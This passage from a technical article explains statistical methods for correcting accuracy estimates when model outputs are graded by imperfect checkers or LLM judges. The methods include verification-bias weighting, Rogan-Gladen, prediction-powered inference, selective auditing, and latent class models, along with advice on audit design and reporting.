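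This method requires random samples and a reliable auditor, but no assumptions about the checker's mistakes. The auditor could also ignore the checker, review 200 outputs drawn at random from all 1,000 and report the share that are right. That estimate is also unbiased, but its standard error is 3.5 percentage points, and reducing it to 2.5 would take about 385 audits.

### When the audit finds too few mistakes

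The same weighting can correct a test's measured sensitivity and specificity when only some cases received the better check. Begg and Greenes proposed this correction for medical tests. It assumes that only the test result influenced which patients received the better check.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example of 500 people who have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 people, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 turn out to have cancer. It looks normal in 400, of whom 40 have a biopsy and 5 turn out to have cancer. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan's sensitivity is 50 out of 55, or 91%. But only one in ten people with a normal scan had a biopsy, so the scan probably missed about 50 cancers in total. Scaling up the abnormal group in the same way gives about 67 detected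 cancers, so the corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

That correction depends on five patients whose biopsies found cancer after a normal scan. If there had been only 2, which could easily happen by chance, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. With 1 it would be 87%, and with none 100%. The estimated share of people with cancer changes much less, from 23% with 5 such patients to 17% with 2. An audit too small to measure a checker's error rates may therefore still give a usable score for the model.

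Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people, about 10% of whom received the better check. They measured accuracy with the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. The true value was 0.750. In five repetitions on the same data, the number of false negatives found ranged from 0 to 4 and the corrected area ranged from 0.550 to 0.852. The area didn't rise steadily with the number of false negatives. It was 0.812 in the repetition that found none, and 0.550 and 0.690 in the two repetitions that found two each.

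Over 2,000 repetitions, the corrected areas averaged close to the true value, but the 95% intervals contained it only 77% of the time. Checking more people helped only if it found more false negatives. When Cronin and Vickers checked 60% of people but almost nobody with a low test result, the intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time.

### Reusing a checker's error rates

To use the Rogan-Gladen correction, someone first has to estimate the checker's two error rates on a calibration set, a sample of outputs that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected score, which is the square of its standard error:

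variance = [m(1 − m)/n + (1 − t)² × a(1 − a)/w + t² × r(1 − r)/c] / J²

Here m is the measured rate on n outputs, t is the corrected rate, and a and r are the false accept and false reject rates. The calibration set contains w wrong outputs and c correct ones. Grading more outputs shrinks only the first term, and the other two shrink only if people label more calibration outputs.

If the calibration set has 100 wrong and 100 right outputs, the standard error for the checker above is 3.8 points, even if the checker grades an unlimited number of outputs. The auditor would have done better to ignore the checker and score the model directly with the same 200 labels.

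Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats human labels alone. If the two error rates are equal, both must be below about 15%. They tested seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. None was accurate enough, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met the condition on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

The correction worked as intended. In 100 random splits of the Chatbot Arena data, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. But the intervals were wide, at 18 to 27 points on average.

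The method fails when J is small because it divides by J². Suppose another checker makes each kind of error 40% of the time, so J is 0.2. It also passes 520 of the 1,000 outputs, but the corrected score has a standard error of 18 points. If the calibration set happened to give a false reject rate of 50%, the estimated J would be 0.1 and the corrected score would be 120%.

The method's advantage is that people can use one calibration set for many models, as long as the checker's error rates are the same for each.

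### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method, usually called PPI, that corrects the checker's average error without estimating its error rates separately. For example, the checker passes 52% of all the outputs. An auditor reviews a random 200 and finds that 120 are right, while the checker passed 104 of them. The checker's pass rate is therefore 8 points too low on the sample, and adding 8 points to the overall 52% gives an estimate that 60% of all the outputs are right.

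A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the checker counts:

estimate = share right in the audit + λ × (pass rate on all outputs − pass rate in the audit)

If the audited sample has a higher share of passes than the full set, it probably has a higher share of correct outputs too, so the formula lowers the estimate. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the checker. The best value is about 0.67 for the first checker and 0.19 for the weak one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that if the labels come from a different model's outputs, λ has to be 1/J, which turns PPI++ into the Rogan-Gladen correction. For the weak checker, λ would then be 5.

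The table compares the methods on the running example. Each method uses 200 labels, and the standard errors include only the uncertainty from those labels.

| Method | J = 0.7 | J = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the checker | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Audit 100 passes and 100 failures | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 3.8 | 18 |
| PPI | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| PPI++ | 2.5 | 3.4 |

The two-sided audit and PPI++ are about equally precise because they use the same information. Neither does worse than an estimate that ignores the checker, even when the checker is weak. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, in large samples, PPI always has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction.

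Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that a judge can reduce the number of labels needed by any unbiased method of this kind by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. This factor is about 1.9 for the checker with a J of 0.7 and 1.04 for the weak one. If the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's own answers, the factor is at most 2, however many outputs the judge grades. This is common, because new models are often better than the judges available to grade them. On real benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found larger savings only when the best models judged much weaker ones.

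PPI and PPI++ assume that the audited outputs are a random sample of the outputs being scored. Suppose the 200 labels came from an older model that is right 40% of the time, and the checker has the same error rates on both models. The checker would pass 38% of the older model's outputs, so PPI would add only 2 points and score the new model at 54% instead of 60%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 60%. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, but their argument depends on stable error rates, and the judges' error rates were not stable in the earlier comparison of Gemma and Qwen on biology questions.

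PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead in that comparison, but it estimated the lead at about 14 points instead of 4.8, and its intervals mostly excluded the true gap. The estimate was almost the same with either judge. This suggests that the labelled sample happened to favour Gemma, because PPI++ relies mainly on that sample when the judge is poor. On the mathematics questions, its estimates were off by about a point and its intervals included the true value.

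### When to target the audit

A random audit spends much of its budget on outputs that are almost certainly fine. Suppose a judge has graded a very large set of outputs and given a confidence score with each verdict. It has low confidence in a fifth of its verdicts, and 40% of those are wrong. Of the rest, 2.5% are wrong, so its overall error rate is 10%. An auditor who can review 200 outputs could divide them between the two groups in several ways.

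| Low-confidence reviews | Other reviews | Errors found | Standard error of the estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 160 | 20 | 1.8 points |
| 90 | 110 | 39 | 1.6 |
| 175 | 25 | 71 | 2.6 |
| 200 | 0 | 80 | no estimate |

An auditor who wants to fix as many mistakes as possible should review only low-confidence verdicts. For measuring the error rate, targeting those verdicts moderately helps a little, but targeting them heavily is worse than not targeting at all, because each of the few confident verdicts reviewed has to represent many others. If the auditor reviews no confident verdicts, nobody can tell how many of them are wrong.

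*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines the two aims for a continuing stream of AI decisions. An auditor reviews every decision below a confidence threshold and spot-checks the rest at a fixed rate. At a rate of 5%, an error found in a spot check counts as 20, because the auditor would have missed about 19 like it. Each spot-check error raises the threshold sharply, while each error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. If the target is for at most 10% of errors to escape review, one spot-check error raises the threshold 170 times as far as one error found below the threshold lowers it.

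Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors that escape review approaches the target even if the confidence scores are poor, because poor scores only make the auditor review more decisions. The guarantee assumes that the auditor catches every error in the decisions reviewed, and it is weak if errors are rare. In tests on harmful requests, text annotation and data labelling, the approach met its targets with substantially fewer reviews than the comparison methods.

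Evaluators can also have two ordinary reviewers check each audited output and ask an expert to settle some of the cases. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) send the expert most disagreements and some agreements. A statistical model predicts the expert's verdict from the reviewers' verdicts and other information, and the expert's actual verdicts are then used to correct the predictions. For example, if both reviewers pass 100 outputs, the model might predict that the expert would pass 90% of them. If the expert then reviews a random 10 and passes 8, the corrected estimate is 80%, because each of the 10 represents ten outputs.

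In simulations, Chew and Williams used these labels to estimate the share of positive items. When they treated the two reviewers' majority verdict as the truth, the 95% intervals contained the right share only 43% to 82% of the time, depending on how hard the labelling was, because both reviewers made mistakes on the same difficult items. With the expert correction, the intervals contained the right share about 95% of the time. The corrected estimates were also 19% and 12% more precise than estimates from the expert's verdicts alone in the two easier settings, but barely more precise in the hardest. Experts can therefore concentrate on disagreements, as long as every agreement has a known, nonzero chance of review, unlike in discrepant analysis, where agreements are never reviewed.

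*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows that an audit of only one group can miss errors that bias an estimate. A language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job adverts as remote or not. Almost all the adverts it labelled remote were remote, so it would have passed the usual check of flagged records. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those paid about 8% more than the similar remote jobs it caught. Based on the model's labels, remote jobs paid about 9% more than other jobs, compared with about 15% more after correction.

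Finding such misses takes a lot of reading because they are scattered among the many unflagged adverts, where one sampled advert could represent 300 records. Farahat therefore read more of the adverts where missed remote jobs were most likely.

### Combining several imperfect checks

When evaluators have several mediocre checks but no clearly better one, they can use a composite reference, which combines the checks' verdicts by a rule chosen in advance. Leaving the index test out of the composite avoids incorporation bias, according to *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019).

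Suppose two test suites each accept 20% of wrong programs and reject 5% of right ones, so each has a J of 0.75. If a program must pass both and their errors are independent, the false accept rate falls to 4% and the false reject rate rises to about 10%, which raises J to 0.86. If both suites instead accept exactly the same wrong programs, the false accept rate stays at 20% while the false reject rate still rises to about 10%, so J falls to 0.70, lower than for either suite alone.

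Latent class models treat the truth as unknown and estimate it together with each judge's error rates. Dawid and Skene's version can start with the majority vote as a provisional answer key. The program measures each judge's error rates against that key, gives more weight to the judges that seem reliable, computes a new key, and repeats until the results stabilize.

Judges' accuracy can be estimated without an answer key if their errors are independent. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, whether the output is right or wrong, any two of them agree on 68% of outputs (both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%). The calculation also works in reverse, so an agreement rate of 68% implies that each judge is 80% accurate.

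Now suppose the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.44, as in the earlier example with nine judges. They agree on 82% of outputs, and a model that assumes independent errors estimates their accuracy at 90%. This estimate is too high because shared errors also produce agreement. With three judges, the model's fit generally can't reveal the problem, because the model estimates seven quantities (three pairs of error rates and the share of right outputs) from only seven independent figures. With more judges, a model can include correlations, but Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which models with different assumptions about correlation all fitted the data well and gave different error rates.

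*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested Dawid and Skene's method on real LLM judges. On MNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the method was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote. It raised accuracy on one of the other three datasets from 88.7% to 89.5%. On three of the four datasets, the best single judge beat every way of combining the votes, but identifying that judge requires trusted answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, recommend using trusted examples to choose a voting method. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system appeared significantly better only when they ignored the judges' shared errors.

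### When no better check exists

All the corrections that give a single figure need either some trustworthy labels or an assumption in their place, such as independent errors. Without labels, evaluators can still state a range. If they assume that the checker's false accept rate is at most 10% and its false reject rate at most 20%, a measured score of 52% means that the true rate is between 47% and 65%, apart from sampling error. The true rate could fall outside this range if either error rate exceeds its assumed limit.

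Disagreement between judges also limits how accurate they can both be. If two judges give opposite verdicts on 30 of 100 outputs, one of them must be wrong each time, so at least one judge is wrong on 15 or more. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) develops this kind of reasoning without assuming that errors are independent. This reasoning can prove that some judge falls short of a required accuracy, but not that judges who agree are right.

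Evaluators can also plant mistakes in good outputs and count how many the checker catches. They know for certain where these mistakes are, but planted mistakes may be easier to catch than the ones a model makes itself.

Adjusting for a suspected bias without labels is risky. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tests a correction for judges that favour long answers. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, people also preferred the longer ones. The correction therefore removed useful information, and the judge identified 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%.

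Using a model's answers as the key can reverse a ranking. Suppose the key comes from a model that is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. Two newer models get all of those questions right and some others too, for overall accuracies of 80% and 90%. The less accurate one agrees with the key on 90% of questions and the more accurate one on only 80%, because each extra question a newer model gets right is one the key has wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal happens whenever the newer models are right on everything the older one gets right. In such cases, evaluators should call the figure "agreement with the older model" rather than "accuracy".

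### Designing and reporting the check

Good design can prevent some errors that are hard to correct afterwards. Auditors should get passes and failures mixed together, without the checker's verdict or the model's name. Farahat found some evidence that hiding information matters. A reader's decisions about which jobs were remote tracked pay about three times as steeply when the salaries were visible as when they were hidden, although the difference could have been due to chance.

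Evaluators should also finalize the answer key before they see any model's outputs. If they later find a mistake in it, they should regrade every model's responses, including those already marked right. Checking a random sample of questions for more mistakes is fairer than checking only the questions where one model lost points.

When comparing models, auditors should review the same share of passes for each model, and likewise the same share of failures. Models that perform similarly take many audits to tell apart. If auditors review 100 passes and 100 failures from each of two models like the one above, the 95% interval for the gap between them is about ±7 points. Narrowing that to ±2 points would take about 4,800 audits in total, although testing both models on the same tasks can reduce the number.

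Even a judge with a high agreement rate needs a correction. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found in simulations that, for many measures of agreement, false findings were most common when the judge agreed almost perfectly with people. This is probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one system looks statistically significant. Arawjo recommends using PPI with at least 15 human labels, and not using a judge at all if ρ² is below 0.2. Above 0.4, the judge is worth using. The checker with a J of 0.7 is just above that threshold, with a ρ² of 0.47, while the weak one has a ρ² of 0.04.

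*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends that researchers report the judge's error rates and J separately for each model, how many labels they used, whether the models shared a calibration set, and which sources of uncertainty the intervals cover. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, recommend also reporting how the judging software handled unreadable verdicts. Changing the judge can change a score even when the responses stay the same. They found that newer versions of a judge were not reliably better.

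Medicine has had similar rules for years, including the STARD guideline and QUADAS-2, a set of questions for judging whether a study's design could have biased its results. Several items from both also apply to AI evaluation.

| What STARD or QUADAS-2 asks about | What to report for AI outputs |
|---|---|
| The reference standard and the reasons for choosing it | The version of the tests, key or judge, and any known faults |
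| Whether its assessors knew the index test result | Whether auditors saw the verdict or the model's name |
| Whether every patient had the same reference standard | How many passes and failures auditors reviewed for each model |
| Missing and unclear results | Outputs that were cut off, left out or too ambiguous to grade |
| Index test results set against reference results | All four counts of right and wrong passes and failures |

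Evaluators should also record each output's chance of being audited, because the weights depend on it. Chew and Williams warn that their method can't correct an audit if nobody recorded its selection rules.
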